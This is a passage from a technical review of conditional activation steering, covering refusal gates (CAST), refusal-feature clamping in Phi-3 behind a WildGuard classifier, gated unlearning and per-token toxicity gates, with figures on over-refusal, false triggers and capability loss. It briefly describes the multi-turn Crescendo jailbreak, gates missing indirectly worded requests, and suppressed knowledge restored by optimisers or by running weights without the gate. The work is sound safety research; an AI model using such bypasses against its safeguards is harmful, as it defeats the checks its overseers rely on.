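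A reply counted as a refusal if a trained classifier labelled it one, or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal", "harm" and "consequences". A reply that explained how to commit fraud and then warned of the consequences would therefore count as a refusal. If the program searched for plain strings, so would a reply with the word "charming", which contains "harm". Such errors can't have been common on the Alpaca prompts, at least for the small Qwen model, since its refusal rate there without steering was zero. They matter more for harmful prompts, where even a compliant answer is likely to mention harm, and they could inflate the refusal rate both before and after steering.

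Lee and colleagues did not measure capability or fluency in the paper or its appendices. They ran no exam questions or arithmetic problems and did not rate the quality of answers. A false trigger can spoil an answer without causing a refusal, so a count of refusals could miss some of the damage. Unconditional steering made Danube refuse only 46% of harmless prompts, so over half of its false triggers under CAST might have produced a steered answer rather than a refusal. If so, CAST's rise of 1.2 percentage points in refusals would correspond to a false trigger rate of about 2.6%.

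The results also cover only one threshold per model. Lee and colleagues show that moving the threshold makes the gate stricter or looser, but they don't explore this further, so it is unclear how many of the missed harmful prompts a looser gate would have caught, or how many more harmless ones it would have caught with them.

### Single categories and semantic distance

A second set of experiments used more closely matched prompts. Lee and colleagues took 1,300 Alpaca instructions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, while keeping a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Write three actions for a heist". They built a condition vector for each category by contrasting it with the other four and the original instructions.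 Because sentence structure differed little between categories, the detector had to rely more on subject matter.

With these vectors, a model can refuse one category and answer the rest. If the comparison is reversed, the model answers only the chosen category, so a health assistant, for example, could refuse everything that does not look like a health question. The operator then needs no list of forbidden topics, because the detector only has to recognise the permitted one. In the tests, this approach also worked on four categories that were not used to build the vectors: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware.

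Restricting a model to a permitted topic worked better for some topics than for others. Restricting it to hate speech made it refuse other requests more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did. To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to turn each prompt into a vector representing its meaning. They measured the average cosine distance between the permitted category's training prompts and the test prompts from all other categories. The greater this distance, the more the restriction increased refusals outside the permitted category.

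With the comparison reversed, a miss is an off-topic request that the detector wrongly classifies as permitted. A question about the penalties for insider trading could be a request for a legal opinion, financial advice or help planning a crime, and its activations probably resemble those of all three. Hate speech has a more distinctive vocabulary, so fewer requests fall near its boundary.

Five permitted categories provide only limited evidence of a correlation. The measure of success also counts refusals of off-topic requests but not refusals of permitted ones, so a gate that fired on everything would score perfectly even if it made a legal assistant refuse legal questions. Still, semantic distance helps explain why the gate rarely confused Alpaca instructions with harmful requests in the main experiment, since the instructions are far in meaning from most of those requests.

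For most categories, steering restricted the model better than an instruction in the prompt to answer only the permitted kind of request.

### Joining conditions with OR

An operator who wants to block several categories can join their conditions with OR, so the model refuses if any condition fires. Lee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which already refused hate speech and crime planning. They added conditions for legal and health questions, and the model still answered the benign prompts.

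Each added condition is another chance for a false trigger, however. If n conditions have false trigger rates f₁ to fₙ and their errors are independent, the joint rate is

f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

If five conditions each fire on 2% of benign prompts and their errors are independent, at least one fires on 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of those prompts. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the true rate could range from 2%, if all five conditions fire on the same prompts, to 10%, if no two ever do. To keep the combined rate at 2% with independent errors, the operator would have to lower each condition's rate to about 0.4%, which means stricter thresholds and more misses.

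The extra conditions barely raise recall within a category. Suppose the hate speech condition catches 90% of hate speech, and the other four fire on hate speech as rarely as they do on benign prompts. The joint gate then catches 90.8%. Adding conditions helps the gate cover more categories, but a single broad detector may do that with fewer false triggers. The harmfulness vector in the main experiment covered all 45 Sorry-Bench categories while adding 2.2 percentage points of harmless refusals in the small Qwen model. Forty-five separate conditions at 2% each would fire on about 60% of benign prompts if their errors were independent. Separate conditions make more sense when the operator has to choose which topics to block.

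Lee and colleagues also combined conditions that add the refusal vector with conditions that subtract it, so that a model would start refusing some categories of prompt and stop refusing others. They found that this tended to weaken the new refusals. If a prompt meets both kinds of condition, the two changes partly cancel.

### CAST's gate with other methods and behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) introduced *SteeringControl*, a benchmark for the side effects of steering, which they later expanded and renamed *SteeringSafety*. The expanded version includes 75 runs with CAST's gate, covering five steering methods, five target behaviours (refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias) and three models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B).

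For refusal, the benchmark steers models to stop refusing, the reverse of CAST's main experiment. It omits steering towards refusal because that is known to end in blanket refusal. CAST's gate is meant to prevent blanket refusal, so the benchmark does not replicate the central result of Lee and colleagues, but it does test whether the same kind of gate limits side effects elsewhere.

The benchmark measures effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

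effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score).

For example, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% is an effectiveness of 50%. A second measure, entanglement, is how much scores change on untargeted behaviours, such as flattery, moral judgement and political views.

Siu and colleagues compared three set-ups. The standard one has no gate but uses a filter, which rejects any combination of vector and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on Alpaca prompts. The second has neither a gate nor a filter and uses the vector and strength that work best on the target. The gated set-up also has no filter, but it steers only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a condition vector.

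Dropping the filter allows stronger steering. For one method on Llama, the best strength found for reducing hallucinations that contradict a supplied passage was 1 with the filter and 3 without it, and removing the filter raised the validation score from 0.493 to 0.655. Across the benchmark, removing the filter made steering more effective on refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement. Gating eliminated much of this added entanglement. For refusal, gated steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to the standard level. For hallucination, it was usually more effective than both standard and unfiltered steering and added only a little entanglement. In the best case Siu and colleagues highlight, gated steering reduced Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5% on prompts with inconsistent source material.

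The gate did poorly on bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to false triggers. They calibrated the gate on Alpaca prompts, and the bias prompts were too similar to these for the gate to tell them apart, as expected when prompts are semantically close. The choice of condition vector may also have contributed. For simplicity, they took it from the candidate steering vectors, which for bias come from contrasting right and wrong answers. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may not separate questions about bias from other questions. There was also less to gain, since even successful steering against bias stayed below 20% effectiveness. For explicit bias, the search chose the same vector and strength with and without the filter in 14 of 15 cases, so dropping the filter rarely allowed stronger steering.

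Some side effects remained even where the gate helped. When gated steering targeted hallucinations that contradict a supplied passage, Llama also complied with some harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, showed far more explicit bias and became worse at moral judgement. Shifts this large mean that the gate was firing on prompts from those other tasks.

Reasoning tests would have revealed little of this. The benchmark's average reasoning scores moved by less than 2% whichever behaviour was the target, while its averages for social behaviours and for moral and political judgements moved by more than 10% on Llama.

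## Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3, with and without a prompt classifier

Lee and colleagues counted refusals but did not check whether steering made their models worse at exam questions or arithmetic. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tested this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2024, revised 2025), using Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. The evidence is early, and the gated experiment, reported in a short appendix, covers one model, one classifier and one steering strength. It is still useful because it measures over-refusal and lost capability separately, with and without a gate.

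### Clamping a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a model's activations. It converts each activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and many features are active mainly on text about one recognisable subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the output of Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. At most 32 features are active on any one token.

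Clamping means setting a feature to a fixed value c, whatever value z the autoencoder gave it, before rebuilding the activation. O'Brien and colleagues also add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so the only change left is

h' = h + (c − z)d,

where d is the feature's direction in activation space. Clamping is therefore a kind of vector addition, slightly weaker on tokens where the feature is already active.

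To find a refusal feature, they asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 on 250 prompts sampled from one of their own test sets and chose the one that raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, to 97%. It also raised refusals of safe prompts to 65%. With the second-ranked feature, the model refused 84% of unsafe prompts and only 18% of safe ones.

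### What clamping on every prompt costs

Most of the test prompts come from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which released a safety classifier of the same name and labelled prompts for training and testing it. The prompts include direct requests and jailbreaks disguised as role play or research.

Clamping the chosen feature to 12 on every prompt raised the refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts from 58.33% to 96.02%, but it also raised the rate on safe ones from 6.03% to 68.36%. Accuracy fell from 68.80% to 35.98% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and from 82.50% to 35.56% on GSM8K.

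The steered model scored lower because it answered questions incorrectly, not because it refused them. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among its benchmark answers and found none. On MMLU, it picked option C far more often than any other. In one of the arithmetic errors they print, the model replied "270.0" when the correct answer was 30, and it showed no working, although every example in its prompt did. Accuracy dropped in every MMLU subject, including those with nothing that could plausibly prompt a refusal.

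The mismatch between over-refusal and lost capability was even clearer in Llama 3.1 8B. With one refusal feature clamped to 2.5, Llama refused 79.97% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, up from 59.81%, and 11.85% of safe ones, up from 3.07%. Its refusals of safe XSTest prompts stayed at 8.00%. (The paper's main text gives this last figure as 60.65%, but that is the GSM8K score from the same row, and the fuller table in the appendix gives 8.00%.) GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.85% to 60.65%. Raising the clamp to 3 cut it to 7.05%, while refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose only to 9.60%. An operator who checked for side effects with XSTest alone would have seen little sign that the model had lost most of its ability to do school arithmetic.

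Amplifying a philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini also lowered benchmark scores, in some cases by more than amplifying the refusal feature did, so the damage isn't specific to refusal. It also led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. O'Brien and colleagues do not know why amplifying one feature has such wide effects.

Weaker steering harms capabilities less and may be enough against some attacks. Clamping the chosen feature and the second-ranked feature to 4 cut the success rate of one type of automated jailbreak from 53.75% to 13.00%, while MMLU scores fell by three points and GSM8K scores rose by two. However, in preliminary tests with single features, answers usually began to change only at clamp values above 10, where the capability losses are large.

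### The WildGuard classifier as a gate

In the gated version, the WildGuard classifier first labels each prompt safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the system clamps the feature to 12. If it is safe, the model runs normally, without the autoencoder. This is a hard per-prompt gate like CAST's, except that the detector is a separate language model that processes the text of the prompt. The detector has 7 billion parameters, more than Phi-3 Mini.

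| Measure (%) | Unsteered | Clamped on every prompt | Clamped behind the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unsafe WildGuard prompts | 58.33 | 96.02 | 85.90 |
| Refusals, safe WildGuard prompts | 6.03 | 68.36 | 9.10 |
| Refusals, unsafe XSTest prompts | 90.50 | 94.00 | 94.50 |
| Refusals, safe XSTest prompts | 21.60 | 45.60 | 22.00 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80 | 35.98 | 66.19 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.00 | 53.82 | 65.65 |
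| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50 | 35.56 | 84.69 |

On the WildGuard prompts, the gate kept 73% of the refusals of unsafe requests that ungated steering added, but only 5% of the added refusals of safe ones. On the 250 safe XSTest prompts, gated steering added one refusal. This is good selectivity, but most of the added refusals would still be needless in ordinary traffic, where few requests are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful and all of them resembled the WildGuard prompts, the gated model would refuse about 28 more harmful requests and 304 more harmless ones than the unsteered model.

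Gated steering did much less damage than ungated steering with similar refusal rates on unsafe WildGuard prompts, so gentler steering does not explain the result. The gated version refused 85.90% of unsafe prompts and 9.10% of safe ones, and scored 66.19% on MMLU. Clamping the same feature to 10 on every prompt led the model to refuse 90.65% of unsafe prompts and 40.63% of safe ones, with an MMLU score of 58.62%. Clamping the runner-up feature to 12 on every prompt led it to refuse 79.10% of unsafe prompts and 19.47% of safe ones, with an MMLU score of 57.51%.

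The gated capability scores are harder to interpret. If the gate had stayed off for every exam question, MMLU accuracy should have stayed at 68.80%. False triggers on about 8% of the questions could account for the drop to 66.19%, but not for the two-point rise in GSM8K, since steering more than halves that score. O'Brien and colleagues also ran Phi-3 Mini through the autoencoder with nothing clamped. It scored 66.46% on MMLU and 85.67% on GSM8K, within a point of the gated results. That run presumably left out the correction for reconstruction error, because with the correction the activations would not have changed at all. Perhaps harmless prompts in the gated run also went through the autoencoder, contrary to the paper's description, or perhaps scores vary by a couple of points between runs. The gate prevented nearly all of the capability loss, but we can't tell from these scores how often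 it fired on exam questions.

The test also favoured the gate, because the WildGuard test prompts come from the same process that produced much of the classifier's training data. Rao and colleagues had also generated harmless training prompts modelled on XSTest's ten categories of alarming but safe questions, so XSTest was not entirely new to the classifier either. With real users' prompts, the gate would probably produce more false triggers and more misses.

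The same classifier also judged whether replies to the WildGuard prompts were refusals, so its mistakes as a judge could be related to its mistakes as a gate. For example, if it classifies a prompt as harmful, it might also be more likely to classify an ambiguous reply as a refusal. This is probably a smaller problem, because the classifier detected refusals with an F1 of 92.8% in a separate test on replies to XSTest prompts. The gate also caused almost no over-refusal on XSTest, where O'Brien and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge.

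O'Brien and colleagues tested the gate only on single prompts. Without a gate, clamping the refusal feature to 12 also reduced the average success rate of Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns, from 55.92% to 32.58%. A gate that reads one message at a time could easily miss the early turns, and they expect conditional steering to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, as prompt classifiers are known to be. A system prompt telling the model to refuse persistent harmful requests lowered Crescendo's success rate slightly further, to 29.36%, and barely changed MMLU or GSM8K scores, but it made the model refuse 55.20% of the safe XSTest prompts.

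### Estimating how many unsafe prompts the gate caught

Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose by 27.57 points with the gate and by 37.69 without it. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to unsafe prompts that the classifier labelled safe. They do not say how many there were, but if a gate keeps a share of the gain equal to its recall, then

implied recall = 27.57 / 37.69 ≈ 73%.

This assumes that steering would have helped the missed prompts as much, on average, as the ones the gate caught, which there is good reason to doubt. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested WildGuard and other detectors in front of a newer model and found that they caught the harmful requests the model refused more often than the ones it answered. Both the model and the detectors were more likely to treat indirectly worded requests as harmless. If the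 same is true of Phi-3 Mini, steering had less to add on the prompts the gate caught than on those it missed, and the gate's actual recall was higher than 73%.

The classifier's published score points the same way. Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 88.9% for detecting harmful prompts on their test set. Even if precision were perfect, that would require a recall of at least

0.889 / (2 − 0.889) ≈ 80%.

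The gate may have missed fewer prompts than the simple estimate suggests if steering would have had a larger effect on the prompts it missed. If recall was exactly 80%, for example, steering raised refusals by about 34 points on the prompts the gate caught and would have raised them by about 51 points on the ones it missed.

### Letting the feature gate itself

A separate classifier would be unnecessary if the refusal feature were active only on harmful prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by multiplying the feature's natural value instead of replacing it with a constant. A value of zero stays zero when multiplied, so in principle the feature would act as its own soft gate, steering the model strongly where it was already active and not at all elsewhere.

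Multiplying the refusal feature did not make the model's refusals more selective. A factor of 100 left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged, but it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.60% to 32.80% without adding any refusals of unsafe ones. A factor of 500 raised refusals of safe prompts to 74.00%, while refusals of unsafe prompts rose only from 90.50% to 91.50%. It also cut MMLU accuracy to 1.80%. Since guessing would score about 25%, the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers to most questions.

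Multiplying a feature that is at zero has no effect, so the refusal feature must have been active on MMLU questions. It was probably only weakly active, since multiplying it by 100 had so little effect. The method may also have amplified weak activations that the autoencoder normally discards, because O'Brien and colleagues describe multiplying the "pre-activation", the value before the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each token.

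*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes the same difficulty. It reports that at most 19% of features ever reached exactly zero in its data, so a rule that clamps a feature whenever its value is above zero will fire far too often. The paper raised the threshold to fix this. Multiplying a feature's value involves no threshold, so even weak activation on a harmless question produces some steering, and a large enough factor makes that steering strong.

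### Setting the threshold on benign text

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) had more success using feature activity as a detector. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), is for unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. DSG measures how often the relevant features are active across the whole input, rather than reacting to each token separately.

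1. Run the model on text about the unwanted subject and on ordinary text. Select a small set of features, usually 10 to 20, whose squared activations are high on the unwanted text, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary text.
2. For each ordinary passage x, compute ρ(x), the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active.
3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these values, usually the 95th.
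4. When a new input has a ρ above the threshold, clamp all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise change nothing.

The third step sets the false trigger rate directly. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the gate fires on about 5% of the passages used to choose it, and recall depends on how well the detector performs at that rate. Unlike a threshold chosen by F1, this one does not depend on the mix of target and benign examples. Muhamed and colleagues also prove that no other detector has higher recall at the same false trigger rate, provided that an input's relative likelihood of being unwanted text depends only on ρ and never falls as ρ rises. This condition is strong because ρ reflects only how many of the input's tokens activate the selected features.

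A rate of 5% is high for a deployed gate, fifty times the rate that Anthropic set for several of its classifiers. The 5% rate also applies only to text like the calibration text, which was Wikipedia articles in the main experiment. A short question has few tokens, so one or two active tokens can change ρ a lot, and the false trigger rate on real questions could be quite different.

#### Results on hazardous biology

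Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on Gemma 2 2B with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make weapons. They kept only the 522 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. They filtered MMLU in the same way, which left 305 questions, so the unsteered model scores 100% on both tests. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest WMDP-Bio score among those that kept MMLU at 99% or more.

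| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy (%; lower means more forgetting) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DSG | 29.64 | 99.34 |
| RMU, which edits the model's weights | 50.00 | 99.47 |
| Earlier autoencoder method, without a whole-input gate | 59.22 | 99.03 |

DSG brought the model close to guessing on the hazardous questions and lost about two correct answers on 305 MMLU questions. A further experiment tested the gate by comparing DSG with and without its check on the whole input. Without the check, strong clamping removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. With the check, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% and the model forgot the hazardous knowledge at least as well. The version without the check still clamped a feature only on tokens where that feature was active, so this is another case in which a feature's own activity was a poor gate without a threshold on the whole input.

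The MMLU questions were an easy test, however, because they left out the subject closest to the target, where false triggers are most likely. The biology experiment used questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and all the losses were in human ageing, the most biological of the four. When the target was hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the computer science questions with biology ones.

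#### When benign text resembles the target

MUSE, a second benchmark, is a harder test of selectivity. The model has to forget some BBC news articles and retain others in one part, and forget the Harry Potter books but retain a fan encyclopedia about them in the other. On the news articles, DSG cut the model's score on questions about the unwanted text from 29.51 to 0.44, while its score on the retained text fell only from 26.78 to 25.65. On Harry Potter, the score on the unwanted text fell from 33.90 to 1.79, and the score on the retained text rose from 35.28 to 37.10. RMU barely reduced the model's knowledge of the unwanted text in either part.

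DSG was less effective at stopping the model from reciting the unwanted text word for word. Such recitation fell by only about 45% in both parts, even though Muhamed and colleagues lowered the threshold for news to the 90th percentile to reduce it. Without firing rates for these prompts, it isn't clear whether the gate missed them or the clamping was too weak.

Setting the threshold above the 95th percentile let more hazardous questions through, and setting it below the 90th hurt general knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues recommend staying between the two. They also tried DSG with no calibration data, choosing features from written descriptions of what each responds to. The best thresholds they found were 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. A fixed value of ρ that works for one subject may therefore be badly wrong for another, which is a good reason to set it from benign text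 each time.

### Later gated unlearning

Later methods support the general approach, but the papers introducing two of the closest successors do not compare them with DSG. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cites DSG but tests its method, ARIA, only against methods that edit weights. ARIA also sets its threshold to meet a target false trigger rate on benign data. When its detector fires, it replaces the answer with "I don't know", so the user loses the answer on every false trigger. On Gemma 3 1B, MMLU accuracy fell from 35.89% to 34.53%, which suggests that the detector fired on roughly 4% of the questions.

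Li and colleagues traced several false triggers to the style of an answer rather than its subject. One feature the detector used was active on openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity training examples. A threshold limits the rate of such errors on the calibration data, but it does not make the detector respond to subject rather than style, so benign text in a different style could trigger it much more often.

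In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) used steering to make models forget facts about fictional writers, and compared results with and without a gate. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering every input reduced the measure of retained ability to zero, while gated steering kept it within 0.01 of the original model's score. The gate fired on 86% of questions about these writers and 1% of unrelated inputs. When the questions were wrapped in jailbreak prompts, it fired on 74% of them.

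None of these gates removes the knowledge from the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the gate. *CRISP* (2025) avoids this by training the model itself to suppress the unwanted features. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that an optimiser with access to the model's activations could restore nearly all of the suppressed answers even with clamping in place.

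## Reducing toxicity with gates that act at each token

CAST and the WildGuard gate each decide once, before the model starts to answer. That suits refusal, because a harmful request usually arrives in the prompt. Toxic language can appear halfway through a reply, so a detector that reads only the prompt is likely to miss some of it. Two newer methods, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) and GAPS, decide again at every token. Both reduced toxicity more than earlier methods did, with a similar measured loss of capability. However, the capability tests used encyclopedia text and exam questions, which are unlikely to trigger a toxicity gate.

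### Toxic text from innocent prompts

The standard test prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier.

Five language models of the time each wrote 25 continuations of every prompt. They produced at least one toxic continuation for 82% to 90% of the toxic prompts and 44% to 60% of the non-toxic ones. Some non-toxic prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". A gate that recognised toxic prompts perfectly would have stayed off for all of these prompts. In the web sentences the prompts came from, the toxicity of the first half had almost no correlation with that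 of the second (−0.08).

### How false triggers add up over an answer

A per-token gate can catch toxicity as it emerges, but it also has hundreds of chances to fire by mistake. If its false trigger rate on benign tokens is f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in an answer of n tokens is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A false-trigger rate of 0.1% would be very good for a gate that checks each prompt once, but a gate that checks each of 500 tokens at that rate has a 39% chance of at least one false trigger. Reducing that chance to 2% would require a rate of about 0.004% per token.

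In practice, errors are not independent, because each activation carries information from earlier tokens and neighbouring tokens therefore tend to get similar scores. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) shows this for detectors of machine-written text, where adjacent tokens had the most similar scores and the similarity fell with distance. Errors also cluster in particular texts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples of probes that flagged benign exchanges because of specialist terms, and an answer on a specialist subject will repeat those terms.

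Clustering changes how many answers contain a false trigger but not the average number of false triggers, which stays at 0.5 per 500 tokens. If false triggers always came in runs of ten, only about 5% of answers would contain any, but those answers would each have at least ten steered tokens.

Steering away from toxicity at one token also makes the following tokens look less toxic, so the gate is less likely to fire again. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets its thresholds with steering switched on, because thresholds set on unsteered text would have made the gates fire less often than planned. A false trigger rate measured without steering may be wrong for the same reason.

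Steering a single token by mistake does much less damage than steering a whole answer by mistake. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered randomly chosen tokens and found that perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. In their later experiments with a toxicity vector, steering a random 20% of tokens raised the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B's answers to harmless instructions from 23.0 to 25.6. If the increase is proportional to the share of tokens steered, a false trigger rate of 0.1% would add only about 0.01. But this average can hide occasional serious damage, since one changed token in a calculation can make the final answer wrong.

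Averaging the detector's scores over several tokens reduces false triggers. Kramár and colleagues scored whole prompts this way, using the highest average over any run of neighbouring tokens. But averaging can delay a toxicity gate. A slur may take only one or two tokens, so the model could finish writing it before the average crossed the threshold.

### DSAS: a push in proportion to the evidence

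DSAS uses a soft gate. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, first released in December 2025, train a probe for each steered layer. Its output g lies between 0 and 1, and it sets how far the activation h moves towards its steered version T(h):

h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h).

When T adds a vector, this reduces to h' = h + gαv. The probe is a logistic regression:

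g = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ · h + b)),

where θ is a list of weights and b a constant. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. Because they had no labels for individual tokens, they averaged the activations over each sentence, and they reduced each average to five numbers before fitting the probe. At run time the probe scores single tokens.

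At ordinary strength (α = 1), a token with a score of 0.05 gets 5% of the full steering change and one with a score of 0.9 gets 90%, so weak evidence of toxicity causes only a small change. However, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that DSAS works better at higher strengths, and estimated that 2.84 was about right for Gemma 2 2B. At that strength, DSAS changes a token with a score of 0.35 about as much as unconditional steering would at strength 1.

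A soft gate also never switches off completely. Suppose a hard gate steers 2% of benign tokens at full strength, while a soft gate steers every benign token at a tenth of that strength. The soft gate then applies five times as much steering to benign text in total. It does five times as much damage if damage is proportional to strength, but only half as much if damage grows with the square of strength. In the DSAS experiments, perplexity and exam scores deteriorated sharply only at high strengths, which suggests that steering many tokens weakly is less harmful than steering a few strongly.

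#### How good the probe is

On 600 unseen comments, half of them toxic, the probes classified 76% to 80% correctly. Their scores were also close to true probabilities, so roughly half the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic. This holds only when half the text is toxic. If 1% were toxic, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of about 1%, but the gate would still apply half the push. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that DSAS needs only to rank tokens correctly, since the operator sets the overall strength separately. However, the damage to benign text depends on the actual scores of benign tokens.

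They also tested whether the probe identifies toxic words, using 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within a toxic post, a randomly chosen toxic token scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate therefore steers more strongly at toxic words, but it also steers at many of the harmless words around them.

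#### Comparison with unconditional steering

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested three models on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of prompts designed to draw toxic replies, and used a classifier to score the replies for toxicity. To measure capability, they used perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU. They ran each steering method at a range of strengths and plotted the trade-off between toxicity and each capability measure. At any given level of toxicity, models steered with DSAS had lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than models steered by the same method without it.

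For each front, the table gives the least toxic setting that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%, relative to the unsteered model.

| Model | Method | Toxicity (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Unsteered | 25.50 | 13.65 | 60.83 |
| | Unconditional vector | 13.67 | 14.27 | 60.02 |
| | Vector with DSAS | 8.64 | 14.16 | 59.84 |
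| | CAST | 11.46 | 14.28 | 59.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unsteered | 18.53 | 14.81 | 53.08 |
| | Unconditional vector | 4.51 | 15.52 | 51.79 |
| | Vector with DSAS | 3.48 | 14.78 | 51.78 |
| | CAST | 14.07 | 14.83 | 53.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unsteered | 29.39 | 10.66 | 74.19 |
| | Unconditional vector | 14.19 | 11.12 | 73.05 |
| | Vector with DSAS | 9.79 | 11.02 | 73.02 |
| | CAST | 11.13 | 11.12 | 74.27 |

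DSAS removed between 23% and 37% of the toxicity that remained with the unconditional vector. It also improved two other steering methods on all three models. The largest improvement was with LinEAS, which learns a separate rescaling and shift for each coordinate of the activation. On Gemma, adding DSAS to LinEAS lowered toxicity from 6.50% to 2.26%.

Weaker steering alone doesn't explain these gains. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added noise to the probe's training data until it learned nothing useful and gave every token a score of about 0.5. With every token steered at half strength, the results fell on nearly the same front as unconditional steering. DSAS fails in the same way when its probe is useless, because its soft gate then steers all text at about half strength, including benign text, whereas a hard gate might stay off.

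CAST's poor result on Gemma seems to come from misses, since toxicity, perplexity and MMLU all stayed fairly close to their unsteered values. Its detectors reached F1 scores of only 70% to 73% during tuning, whereas a gate that fired on everything would score 67% on a balanced set. The comparison therefore tests DSAS against a weak version of CAST. It may be weak because CAST needs more training examples; Lee and colleagues built their harmfulness detector from 4,050 pairs of prompts.

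### GAPS: a second gate on each coordinate

DSAS sets how strongly to steer each token, then applies the steering vector at that strength to every coordinate of the activation. In September 2026, Fereidouni and colleagues introduced GAPS (Gated Activation steering via Posterior and Separability), which works on top of CAST or DSAS and selects which coordinates to change (out of 2,560 in Gemma 3 4B).

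GAPS first tests whether a coordinate carries any information about toxicity. Fereidouni and colleagues collected activations from 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts and computed the area under the ROC curve for each coordinate, which is the chance that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one. For a useless coordinate this area is 0.5, give or take sampling error with a standard deviation of

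σ₀ = √[(N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12N₁N₂)],

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples. GAPS keeps a coordinate only if its area is more than seven of these standard deviations from 0.5. The test runs once, before deployment.

The second check runs at every token. GAPS models a coordinate's values on toxic text as one bell curve and its values on non-toxic text as another. It then steers the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve.

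For example, suppose a coordinate averages 0.6 on toxic text and 0.2 on non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both.

1. The area under the ROC curve is about 0.71. With 5,000 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.0058, so the area is 37 standard deviations from chance and the coordinate passes.
2. The steering vector's entry for the coordinate is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.
3. At one token, the coordinate's value is 0.7. The toxic curve is 1.6 times as high as the non-toxic one there, which gives a 62% probability of toxicity, so GAPS steers.
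4. If DSAS gives the token a score of 0.8 and the strength is 1, the value changes by 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32, to 0.38.
5. At another token, the value is 0.3. The probability of toxicity is 46%, so GAPS leaves the coordinate alone whatever score DSAS gives.

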